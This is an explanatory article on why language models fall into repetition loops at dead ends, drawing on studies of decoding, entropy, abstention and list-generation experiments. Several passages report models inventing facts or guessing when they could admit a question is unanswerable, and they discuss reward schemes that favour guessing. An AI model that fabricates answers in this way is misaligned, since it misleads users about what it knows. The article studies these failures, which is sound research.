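# Repetition as a language model's fallback when no viable next action exists

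## The claim and the terms it needs

A language model sometimes stops making progress partway through an answer and repeats the same text until it reaches its output length limit. Researchers call this a repetition loop. The repeated text can be almost anything, such as a table row, a run of digits in a long division, or a sentence about stranded whales. In a 2025 transcript, Google's Gemini repeated "I am a disgrace".

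One explanation treats repetition as a fallback, meaning what a model produces when it cannot produce a correct continuation. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model with no plausible continuation tends to repeat earlier text, because that text is already known to be plausible in its context. On this view, a page of repeated apologies and a page of repeated whales have the same origin, and we can infer little from the words in a loop about why it began.

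Ivgi and colleagues distinguish two forms of repetition. A verbatim loop repeats the same string of tokens, while degenerate text repeats a pattern but changes a detail each time, as in a list of web addresses that differ only in their last letter.

### How a model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and this set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. A separate procedure, called decoding, selects one token and adds it to the text. The model then computes a fresh distribution for the longer text, and so on. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

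P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes generation as ending when the output reaches a preset length or the model generates a special end-of-sequence token. Two features of generation matter for loops: everything the model has written, including its mistakes, becomes input for the next token, and the model stops before the preset length only if decoding selects the end-of-sequence token.

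Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. If the model's raw score for token *i* is uᵢ, its probability at temperature *t* is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

A temperature below 1 makes the most probable tokens even more probable, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 makes the model more likely to pick less probable tokens.

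Many programs add a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. According to *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a strong penalty suppresses loops but damages formatting and fluency, while a weak one does not stop them. In one test in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty turned the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

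### Kinds of model, and a short history

A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruct model has had further training in following instructions, and a reasoning model has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Post-training is all training after the initial text-prediction stage.

Repetition was a common fault of early base models. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 73.66 per cent ended in a loop, defined as a phrase of at least two tokens occurring three or more times at the end, compared with 0.28 per cent of human text. Their remedy was nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the loop rate fell to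 0.36 per cent. Looping became less of a problem as models grew and instruction-training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) link its return to the chains of thought used in training, which contain a lot of backtracking and reflection. Instruct models can still loop too. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested two small open models under default settings and found loops in 21 per cent of structured outputs from Qwen3-4B and 16 per cent from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0 and 7 per cent for ordinary prose.

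The type of model affects what sort of loop appears. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, including long divisions, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes, and ran base, instruct and reasoning models on it. Loops of digits turned up at broadly similar rates in all three. Loops of whole sentences were mostly confined to reasoning models:

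| Model | Type | Digit loops | Sentence loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | base | 20.57% | 1.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 18.86% | 10.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | instruct | 17.90% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 19.14% | 37.14% |

The last column is the relevant one because self-criticism is written in sentences. Commercial models did much better on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking mode on fell into sentence loops on 0.29 per cent of the problems, which suggests such loops were rare in that model even on material designed to cause them.

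*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation for why trained networks copy so readily, and finds that the dispute between them is unsettled. One attributes the copying to repetition in the training text, the other to a fault in the trained network. The fallback explanation is compatible with either, because it assumes a tendency to copy and addresses when that tendency determines the output.

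### The claim in four steps

Spelled out, the explanation has four parts.

1. Uncertainty at a dead end. A dead end is a point at which the model can find no continuation that advances the task. No candidate stands out on its merits, so probability spreads thinly over many poor ones.
2. A shift towards copying. Earlier text is still easy to continue or restate. Copying it therefore gains probability relative to everything else, even if its own probability has not moved.
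3. Lock-in. Each copy makes the next copy more probable.
4. Inherited content. What the model copies is whatever the context held. If the context held an apology, the loop may consist of apologies, and it needs no cause beyond the first one.

These parts of the claim can fail separately. The account of the dead end rests on an unstated assumption that the model is unlikely to end the answer, decline to answer or state that the task cannot be done, even though a person would expect one of these exits at that point. Exits are continuations too, so if one had a high probability, greedy decoding would take it and no loop would follow. Duan and colleagues describe impasses before sentence loops in which the model neither reaches a solution nor ends the attempt, but retries.

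The claim that the model shifts towards copying is a modest one about relative probability. Pipis and colleagues distinguish a progress-making action, such as the next step of a proof, from a cyclic action, which returns the model to an earlier state, as when it restates a known fact. A cyclic action of moderate probability can be the most likely one simply because the model has spread the probability of progress over many alternatives that it cannot tell apart.

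Direct measurement provides good evidence for lock-in. Holtzman and colleagues found that the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length, became more probable with each repetition. This was also true of phrases sampled at random, which makes it harder to infer a dead end from a loop. A loop that started by accident, with plenty of good continuations available, could look just like one that started because there were none.

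The idea of inherited content is mostly an inference from the other three. It would explain why a loop keeps its subject, but not where the first apology came from. If models apologise at dead ends much more often than elsewhere, that habit needs a separate explanation.

### The steps in numbers

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

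and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero if one token is certain. With eight equally probable tokens it is 3 bits.

This invented example covers three moments in a loop. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that only a few tokens have nonzero probability and that a single token determines whether the model copies its earlier text.

| Moment | Probabilities | Entropy | Greedy decoding takes |
|---|---|---|---|
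| A clear next step | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | about 0.6 bits | the next step |
| A dead end | copy 0.30; seven alternatives at 0.10 each | about 2.8 bits | the copy |
| After several copies | copy 0.99; the seven share 0.01 | about 0.1 bits | the copy |

The entropy of the middle row is 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.70 × 3.32, or about 2.8 bits. This is close to the maximum for eight tokens, so the distribution is nearly flat. Copying has only 30 per cent of the probability, but greedy decoding still picks it because each of the other tokens is less probable.

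When the next token is sampled at random, the probability of copying depends on the temperature. It is 0.30 at temperature 1, rises to 0.56 at 0.5 and 0.97 at 0.2, and falls to 0.20 at 2. A low temperature can therefore make copying almost certain even when it is only slightly more likely than the alternatives at temperature 1. At higher temperatures, a loop is hard to sustain unless lock-in raises the probability of copying as the loop continues.

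By the last row, lock-in has made the copy so probable that nucleus sampling can no longer escape the loop. With a threshold of 0.95, all eight tokens remain in the sampling set at the dead end, so escape is possible. Once the copy's probability reaches 0.99, it is the only token left in the set, so it must be chosen. Chen and Wang prove that, for any threshold above one half, nucleus sampling is certain to continue the loop at a given token exactly when the model's own probability for the loop's token reaches the threshold.

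A model can therefore be uncertain when a loop begins but nearly certain as it continues. The entropy in the last row is even lower than that of the clear next step, so measuring only the middle of the loop would miss the earlier uncertainty. Duan and colleagues observed entropy falling towards zero at the onset of real loops. Evidence about a dead end has to come from the first copy or before it.

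### Which uncertainty counts

High entropy alone does not indicate a problem. The distribution at the opening of a story can be as flat as the one at the dead end in the table, because dozens of first words would work.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a spread-out distribution there reflects missing knowledge, which is epistemic uncertainty. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, and no amount of training would reduce them to one. This harmless spread is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) gives creative storytelling as a typical source of it. The two can look the same from outside. *Uncertainty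 as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model tends towards a more uniform distribution when it lacks the answer, but may also give several different responses when it has the answer and there are several good ways to put it. The fallback claim concerns only epistemic uncertainty, because it is about dead ends, where almost no continuation moves the text forward as almost any would in a story opening.

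Entropy cannot separate the two cases, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a second model as a reference. They ran a small model and a much larger one from the same family over the same text. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic where the large model was nearly certain. These places tended to be dates, people's names and technical terms. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the small model's internal activations. The classifiers scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike entropy, the activations evidently carry information about which kind of uncertainty the model has.

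Another of their tests concerns copying. They took a prompt, added one of the small model's own candidate tokens as the answer, and then presented the prompt again. They expected a model that lacked knowledge to be more likely to repeat the answer in its context, and a model facing an open question to keep its probability spread over several answers. A predictor built on this idea identified epistemic uncertainty better than chance. This is some evidence that missing knowledge, rather than spread alone, encourages copying. But the copied item in this test is one token long and answers the very question being asked, so the test only loosely resembles a model restating its own paragraph halfway through a failed proof.

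Ivgi and colleagues point out that uncertainty inside a model may never reach the output probabilities, which makes the claim harder to refute. Once the network has settled on a fallback, its final layers may give the fallback's tokens high scores, and the distribution will look confident from the first copied word. In that case, low entropy just before a loop would be only weak evidence against the claim. Their experiments avoid this problem by building the uncertainty into the question, for instance by asking for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five.

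## What counts as a dead end, and why models often do not stop there

A model that has to name 25 Olympic ring colours will run out of correct answers no matter what it knows. In many other dead ends, a correct continuation exists, but the model may lack a fact found in any encyclopedia or fail to choose the right next step from among its candidates. In the fallback explanation, repetition begins with a spread-out next-token distribution, which only some kinds of dead end should produce.

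### Five kinds of dead end

| Dead end | Example | A correct way to continue |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answer exists | "What is the value of a?", with no other information about a | Say that the question has no definite answer |
| An answer exists, but the model has not learned it | A full list of constellations, from a model that has learned only some of them | Give the known ones and say that the list is incomplete |
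| The next step exists, but the model cannot pick it out | Make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 | Divide 8 by 3 |
| The intended output has no token | The seahorse emoji | Say that there is no such emoji |
| Every attempt is rejected | A program that fails a faulty test whatever the model changes | Report the test as faulty |

Only the arithmetic puzzle has a correct continuation that does not involve an exit. Its solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), is hard to find because the first step gives an unpromising fraction.

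When a question has no correct answer, no candidate answer has better support than the others, so probability should spread over them unless the training text happens to favour one. Further knowledge would move probability towards an exit, such as saying that the question has no answer, rather than towards any one guess. A model that has learned to recognise such questions could therefore be almost certain of its next words.

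If an answer exists but the model has not learned it, the model should spread its probability over wrong items of the right type, such as other names or dates. A larger model should be nearly certain at the same point. Ahdritz and colleagues used this contrast to identify epistemic uncertainty. In a long list, the spread should grow as the model uses up the items it can recall.

Asking a model for a long list can cause loops. In *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 instruct models for every episode of a television series, the 88 official constellations or the 151 original Pokémon. At rates as high as 95 per cent, the models fell into a verbatim loop or a list whose entries decayed onto a single answer. These loops could occur even if the models had not run out of knowledge. A model might have learned all 88 constellations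 but lose track of which ones it has already written, and so fail to pick out the next one even though it is available.

Repeated sampling can help separate these two possibilities. A model that cannot pick out the right step still gives it some probability, so it should find the step in some of its attempts, whereas a model that has never learned a name should almost never produce it. The theorem by Pipis and colleagues about hard steps concerns the first case, where the right step exists but does not stand out.

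When the vocabulary lacks the token a model needs, the model can be nearly certain about what should come next and still have no way to write it. Uncertainty may arise only at the last step, when the model assigns probabilities to the available tokens. The distribution will be peaked if one token is much closer to the intended output than any other, and flat if several are equally close.

Each rejected attempt changes the model's distribution over next actions. Suppose a coding assistant runs a test that contains a mistake, so no correct program can pass it. The first fix may look obvious and have a high probability. Each failure should make the fixes already tried less probable and leave weaker candidates, so entropy should rise with each attempt. The context also fills with failed code, error messages and perhaps apologies, all of which the model can copy. Researchers have created this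 situation using impossible puzzles.

A model can also meet more than one kind of dead end in the same task. When it is asked for the seahorse emoji, the problem at first is a missing token, but once it starts to reject its own attempts, it is in much the same position as the coding assistant.

### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, includes a horse, several fish and a dolphin, but no seahorse. *Seahorse Benchmark*, SeahorseBench's set of test questions about the emoji, reports that an X user posted an exchange on 6 September 2025 in which ChatGPT failed to recognise this, and that others began asking other models the same question. *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, from heise online, renders ChatGPT's answer as "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all."

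Theia Vogel, an AI researcher who posts on X as voooooogel, explained the loops in a blog post called *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* Vogel used the logit lens, a technique that takes the model's internal state partway through its layers and passes it straight to the output layer. The result is the token that the model would favour if the computation ended there. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a blog post that credits its explanation to Brian Huang, describes what goes wrong at the output layer. Put together, the process runs like this:

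1. The model begins by saying that the emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible reasons from Vogel: many people whose writing is in the training data believe in the emoji, or the model generalises from all the other sea animals that have one. Unicode did receive a formal proposal for a seahorse, which failed in 2018.
2. After words such as "here it is:", the model builds an internal state for the next token. This state is a vector, meaning a long list of numbers. To write "hello", the model needs a state that resembles the output layer's vector for "hello". For the seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji".
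3. The output layer compares this state with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. None of them corresponds to a seahorse emoji, so the best match is a neighbour, such as a horse or a tropical fish.
4. The wrong emoji becomes part of the context. The text promised a seahorse and now contains a horse, which makes a correction such as "wait, no" probable.
5. The correction leads up to a seahorse emoji again. The model builds much the same internal state as before, and the output layer returns another near match.

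A little algebra shows why the near match is usually a related animal and not, say, the word "seahorse". The output layer scores token *i* by taking the dot product of its vector wᵢ with the internal state h. If we treat the state as a simple sum of a seahorse part s and an emoji part e, then

uᵢ = wᵢ · h ≈ wᵢ · s + wᵢ · e

The word "seahorse" scores well on the first term and badly on the second, while a car emoji does the opposite. A horse emoji scores fairly well on both, so it can score higher overall than either. The output layer cannot return nothing, because the probabilities over the vocabulary add up to 1 and decoding always selects a token.

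Many vocabularies need several tokens to write one emoji. In UTF-8, the horse, tropical fish and dolphin emoji share their first three bytes and differ only in the fourth. A model that writes emoji byte by byte could therefore write three plausible bytes for a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, before reaching the fourth, where no byte is correct.

On this account, the model has a definite target when it starts to write the emoji, rather than many poor continuations to choose from. The error arises when it turns that target into a token. If that is right, some loops begin at a dead end without the uncertainty that the fallback explanation says comes first.

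The seahorse text fits the definition of degenerate text, but it may not come from the same process. It is a series of announcements that each end in a different animal, so a pattern recurs with one detail changed. Degenerate text is supposed to come from copying an earlier pattern. Here, each attempt follows from the same unfinished task, so the attempts would resemble one another even if the model copied nothing from its earlier wording. Repeated failed correction is a better description of how the text begins.

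The distinction would be harder to maintain if a model kept returning to the same emoji, such as a dolphin, so that its corrections became almost verbatim repetition. The model could be copying its earlier output, or its output layer could be giving the same near match for the same internal state. Researchers could test this by replacing the earlier dolphins in the context with another animal and letting the model continue. The new animal should become more likely if the model was copying, while the dolphin should return if the model was only failing repeatedly at the same task. Both processes could also operate together, with failed correction producing the first few repeats and self-reinforcing copying sustaining the rest.

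Some models avoid this position. According to heise online, Gemini and Meta AI answered the question without difficulty because they correctly treated the emoji as nonexistent. They never tried to produce it, whereas a model that has already written "yes, here it is" has to contradict its own text to stop.

### Stopping is always possible

The main objection to the phrase "no viable next action" is that a model always has a next action. It can end its answer or write "this cannot be solved" at any point, just as a person who cannot find a seahorse emoji can say so and move on. In most of the cases in the table, that would also be the right thing to write. The dead end alone therefore cannot explain why the model repeats itself.

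Mathematically the objection is correct. The formula that converts scores into probabilities uses an exponential, which is never zero, so the end-of-sequence token always has some probability, and so does the first word of any sentence admitting defeat. But that probability can be too small to matter. If the model has the same probability q of beginning an exit at each token, the chance that it does so at least once in n tokens is

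1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the chance of an exit at each token, q, is one in ten thousand, the chance of an exit within an output limit of 30,000 tokens is about 95 per cent. If q is one in a million, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, so the model will nearly always run to the limit even though it could stop at any token. These figures assume plain sampling at temperature 1. Nucleus sampling can discard the exit altogether, and lock-in makes it less probable with each copy.

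Defenders of the fallback explanation can reply that an exit is viable for a model only if training has made it probable. This seems right, but it risks being circular. If "viable" just means "probable", then saying that a model repeats itself because it has no viable alternative only means that repetition was the most probable continuation. That is true of any loop under greedy decoding, whatever caused it.

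To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to identify the dead end from the task and separately measure how likely the model is to exit. They might remove a necessary fact from a question and record how often the model declines to answer. The explanation then has two conditions, a task that offers no way to make progress and a model that is unlikely to exit. It attributes looping partly to the model's training, and it makes the testable prediction that making exits more probable will reduce looping on the same tasks.

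### Questions with a missing premise

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that training affects whether a model stops at a dead end. They took 582 school-level word problems from the standard GSM8K set and removed from each one a number needed to solve it. People then checked the altered problems and discarded any that still had a definite answer. Each remaining problem was paired with its original, solvable version. GPT-4o graded the responses, counting one as abstaining if it pointed out the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for the information.

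| Model | Type | Average tokens, original question | Average tokens, missing premise | Abstained when premise was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | instruct | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
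| o1 | reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

The two Qwen models are the most useful comparison because they derive from the same base model. When a premise was missing, the reasoning version wrote about ten times as much as the other and abstained roughly half as often. OpenAI's o1 also wrote more than twice as much as it did on the original questions, but it abstained more often than either instruct model in the table. Reasoning training evidently does not have to make abstention rare.

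Models can fail to stop even on simple questions. Fan and colleagues also wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b), and asked for their values. GPT-4o abstained on 70 per cent of them and DeepSeek-R1 on 6 per cent, or three formulas. When asked only for the value of *a*, DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

In 95.5 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the altered word problems, the chain of thought contained doubt that the question had an answer. The first doubt came at about the second step on average, in responses that averaged 54 steps. Some of these doubts may mean little, since reasoning models write "wait" and "but" freely, and a comparison with responses to the original questions would help show how many. Still, the model abstained only 16.5 per cent of the time, and a failure to detect the dead end seems unlikely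 to explain this when the doubt appears so early.

Studies of internal activations also suggest that a model can correctly represent a dead end and still carry on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable questions but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) looks for two directions in a model's activations, one that tracks whether the model recognises a problem as unsolvable and another that tracks whether the response will state this. The response usually follows the second. Recognising a dead end and stopping there may therefore be partly separate inside the network.

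Instead of stopping, the models write repetitive text, though usually not a verbatim loop. DeepSeek-R1 used "alternatively" about 17 times per response when a premise was missing, compared with fewer than two on the original questions. Fan and colleagues describe responses that keep returning to the question and guessing at what the user meant. They also measured the similarity between steps within responses of more than 50 steps from s1.1, a reasoning model. It averaged 0.50 when a premise was missing and 0.45 when none was. This difference is small and comes only from long responses, so it is weak evidence of copying. The increases in length and retrying are much clearer.

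They think reinforcement learning did too little to discourage long answers, and that other models then picked up the habit by training on the outputs. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. To test whether the habit spreads through outputs, they fine-tuned a small instruct model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses to the undefined formulas. The model then wrote much longer responses to the word problems and abstained less often. Its answers to ordinary questions grew longer too, so it had learned more than a response to missing premises. But because the experiment changed only the training, the drop in abstentions supports the reply to the exit objection.

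*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports, as its title states, the corresponding improvement when training favours efficiency.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on a wider range of questions. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, false premises, outdated information or too little detail. Reasoning fine-tuning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most. Larger models were little better. The weakness is therefore probably not limited to word problems with a missing number, though models released after 2025 may behave differently.

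### Scores that ignore exits

An evaluation can easily overlook a way out of a dead end, as a well-known dispute about puzzles shows. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers tested reasoning models on several puzzles, including River Crossing, in which N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The researchers made the puzzle harder by increasing N but kept k at 3.

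According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the river-crossing puzzle has a solution for any number of pairs N if the boat's capacity k is at least 4. If k is 3 or less, N can be at most 2k − 1, which is 5 for a boat of three. The Apple instances with six or more pairs therefore had no solution, and the automatic scoring recorded every response to them as a failure.

A published reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that models received zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles were unsolvable. The scores cannot confirm this, because a model would receive zero whether it explained why the puzzle was impossible or wrote out a hundred illegal moves. The Apple researchers responded by restricting their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and noted that most models already collapsed at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists. This is a reasonable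 defence of their own conclusion, but it also means that the experiment contained two kinds of dead end: the six-pair puzzle had no solution, and the three-pair puzzle had one that most models could not find.

The same kind of scoring has a lasting effect when it is used in training. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing When to Quit* that reinforcement learning for reasoning typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect answer or a refusal. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, an attempt scores p on average and a refusal scores 0, so attempting is never worse than refusing, however small p is.

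A model may learn nothing from training on impossible problems. A common training method compares each response's score with the average score for a group of responses to the same problem. If every response in the group scores 0, none is better than average, so training does not shift the model towards stopping.

Guan and colleagues changed the scores to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an incorrect answer. An attempt then earns

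p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

on average. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model does better to refuse any problem that it would fail more than half the time. In another version they gave refusals 0.5, which by the same arithmetic moves the threshold to 0.75. The choice of score determines how hopeless a task has to be before stopping pays.

However, better scoring cannot reward refusals if the model never refuses, so Guan and colleagues created some. They took failed attempts, removed the final answer, and added a statement that the model could not solve the problem, followed by a short summary of what it had tried. They trained the model on these alongside the original failures, so the training data directly contrasted stopping with inventing an answer after the same reasoning.

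### Tests that offer a way out

Before changing the training, Guan and colleagues tested five existing models, including Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used Countdown, in which the model has to combine three to eight given numbers to reach a target. Under default conditions, none of the models refused at any level of difficulty, even the hardest, where Qwen3-8B was wrong more than 65 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed self-doubt in under 1 per cent of responses.

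Even when the models were told explicitly that they could admit defeat, over 80 per cent of the futile attempts on the hardest tasks continued. The permission had no effect on gpt-oss-120b, but it led DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B to refuse some problems. A detailed analysis of Qwen3-32B found that its refusals became less accurate as difficulty increased. The proportion it refused fell from 100 to 30 per cent for problems beyond its reach and rose from zero to 10 per cent for problems within its reach. A problem counted as beyond reach if the model got it right in no more than half of its attempts, which means that many of these problems had solutions.

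Changing the training did much more than changing the prompt. Among responses that were not correct, the share in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing fell from 65.5 to 7.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 78.6 to 1.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Judging by the starting figures, the models already refused in some of their failures, so these results should not be compared with the zero under default conditions. The large drop still supports the view that exits are rare because of how developers train models, since the same networks can learn to use them.

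The results on repetition give less support to the fallback explanation. Guan and colleagues sorted failures into three types. Plausible reasoning with a hidden error made up 57 to 68 per cent of failures, and endless new attempts made up 30 to 40 per cent. Repetition of identical steps fell from 13 per cent of failures on the easier problems to 2 per cent on the harder ones. If dead ends lead to repetition, we might expect harder problems to cause more of it.

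These percentages are shares of failures, and failures become more common as difficulty rises, so the overall rate of repetition might not have fallen at all. For example, if a model failed on 10 per cent of easy problems and 65 per cent of hard ones, then 13 per cent of the easy failures and 2 per cent of the hard failures would each be 1.3 per cent of responses at that difficulty. The category also covers only identical steps, and some of the endless attempts may well repeat old ideas in new words, as the responses to questions with a missing premise did. Even so, these figures show that a model at a dead end most often invents something, and that verbatim looping is one of the rarer outcomes.

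None of this work directly tests whether an exit would prevent a loop. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) examines solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in several languages, but its grading records only whether a response finally treated the problem as unsolvable. Every other response counts as an attempt to solve the problem, so a page of repeated text and a coherent wrong answer fall into the same category. Guan and colleagues offered an exit and counted repetition, but did not compare repetition with and without the offer. Ivgi and colleagues tried prompts that allow a model to abstain, but in a simpler setting than long reasoning. No test found so far gives a reasoning model matched solvable and unsolvable problems, adds an explicit option to give up in half the runs, and reports how often the model loops in each condition.

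## Repetition as one of several fallbacks under uncertainty

When a model reaches a dead end and does not stop, it may repeat earlier text or invent facts. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi et al., July 2024) studied when models do each by asking them for more facts than exist and classing each item as correct, invented or repeated. Weak models mostly repeated themselves while stronger ones invented facts, and a single long answer tended to pass from correct facts to invented ones and then to repetition. The newest models tested were Llama 3 models from 2024, so the findings predate today's reasoning models.

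### Asking for 25 colours when there are five

A typical prompt reads "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" and ends with the number 1 on a new line, so the model starts a numbered list. Only blue, yellow, black, green and red are correct, which leaves 20 places with no correct answer. The researchers collected 95 such questions about common knowledge. Their main text gives the maximum number of correct answers per question as 15 and their appendix gives it as 10, so every list has at least ten places that no correct answer can fill.

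They also used three other sets of prompts. The first has 100 questions that ask for lists, such as manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami, with answers taken from Wikipedia. The second puts made-up names into the same questions, so the model has to list, for example, 25 manga by Haru Tanemura. The third asks for biographies of 125 people, ranging from very obscure to very well known.

Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of base models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All eight were trained on the same data, so differences between them should mainly reflect size. The researchers also tested OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, including versions with instruction training. They used greedy decoding for most runs and a temperature of 0.5 for the biographies.

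For the lists, a program counted an item as correct if it closely matched a known answer, as repeated if it had already appeared, and as invented otherwise. Real things in the wrong list therefore counted as invented. When asked for 25 planets, the model once named the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and then repeated the last four to fill the remaining 12 places. The program counted eight correct items, five inventions and 12 repeats, and all the repeats were of wrong answers. After the 25th item, the model wrote out the prompt and began the list again.

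### Degenerate text

Ivgi and colleagues also count rewordings of earlier text, and the same names repeated in a changing order, as degenerate text. The 12 repeats in the planets list fit the second description because the four names recur in no fixed order. An answer about the phases of human sleep is closer to a verbatim loop. It cycles through REM sleep, NREM sleep, wakefulness, light sleep and deep sleep in the same order until item 25.

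A biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, written by Llama 3 8B, contains both forms of repetition. It begins by naming the films she is best known for, including *Snakes on a Plane*. Later it repeats this information in different words, stating that she has appeared in each of them. Eventually it repeats its opening sentences exactly.

The counts of correct, invented and repeated items have no separate category for degenerate text. In the planets list, reordered names count as repeats. In the Pataky biography, ChatGPT 3.5 checked the claims, and most of the reworded ones count as correct or invented, as if they were new. The researchers place degenerate text between invention and verbatim repetition, but they support this with examples and a separate measure of how varied the wording is.

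### Stronger models invent where weaker ones repeat

On the 95 trivia questions, the smallest Pythia models recalled few answers and kept repeating them. Larger ones recalled more and repeated less, but also invented more. OLMo and Llama 2 showed the same trend. With made-up names, where no answer could be correct, the share of invented items rose from about 15 per cent in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30 per cent in larger ones, while repetition fell. None of these models declined to answer.

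The same change occurs during training. After two to four billion tokens of training text, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. With more training, it gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Instruction training also reduced repetition and increased invention, especially in OLMo and Llama 2. It also made models more likely to end the answer early.

Ivgi and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy, with repetition as the simplest fallback and invention as the most complex. This makes sense because inventing a manga title requires some knowledge of what manga titles look like, while copying one requires only the earlier text. However, a stronger model may simply have more answers to give before it starts copying. If it can produce 40 plausible colours, a list of 25 will end before it runs out. It could be just as prone to copying as a small model, but show this only in longer lists.

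The effect of instruction training has another possible explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as Guan and colleagues argue for reasoning models. Instruction training could then lead models to invent more even if they have no hierarchy of fallbacks.

The results for biographies are less clear. Larger Pythia models made more factual claims about very obscure people, and a larger proportion of those claims were wrong. Ivgi and colleagues acknowledge that the paper that introduced their fact-checking method found the opposite, that larger models in a family were generally more accurate.

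### The order within one answer

The hierarchy also seems to appear within a single answer. Pythia-12B almost always listed all the correct items it could, then made-up ones, then repeated itself. There are exceptions, such as a list of halogens that starts with caesium and neon, which aren't halogens, before it reaches fluorine.

To test the pattern, the researchers defined a measure called ShiftScore. They labelled each correct item 3, each invention 2 and each repeat 1. For a list with labels f₁ to fₙ, the paper gives the score as

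ShiftScore = (number of neighbouring pairs with fᵢ₊₁ ≥ fᵢ) / (n − 1)

This inequality appears to be reversed and is probably a misprint for ≤. In the order the researchers describe, the labels go from 3 to 2 to 1, so each label should be less than or equal to the one before it. As printed, the inequality gives a perfect score to a list that runs from repeats to correct answers.

The planets list shows how much this matters. It has 24 neighbouring pairs, and in 22 of them both labels are the same.

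| Order of the same 25 labels | Score with ≥, as printed | Score with ≤, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, invented, repeated | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Repeated, invented, correct | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Random order, on average | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both block orders score far above random, whichever inequality we use. ShiftScore therefore mostly measures whether items of the same kind are grouped together and is much less sensitive to which kind comes first.

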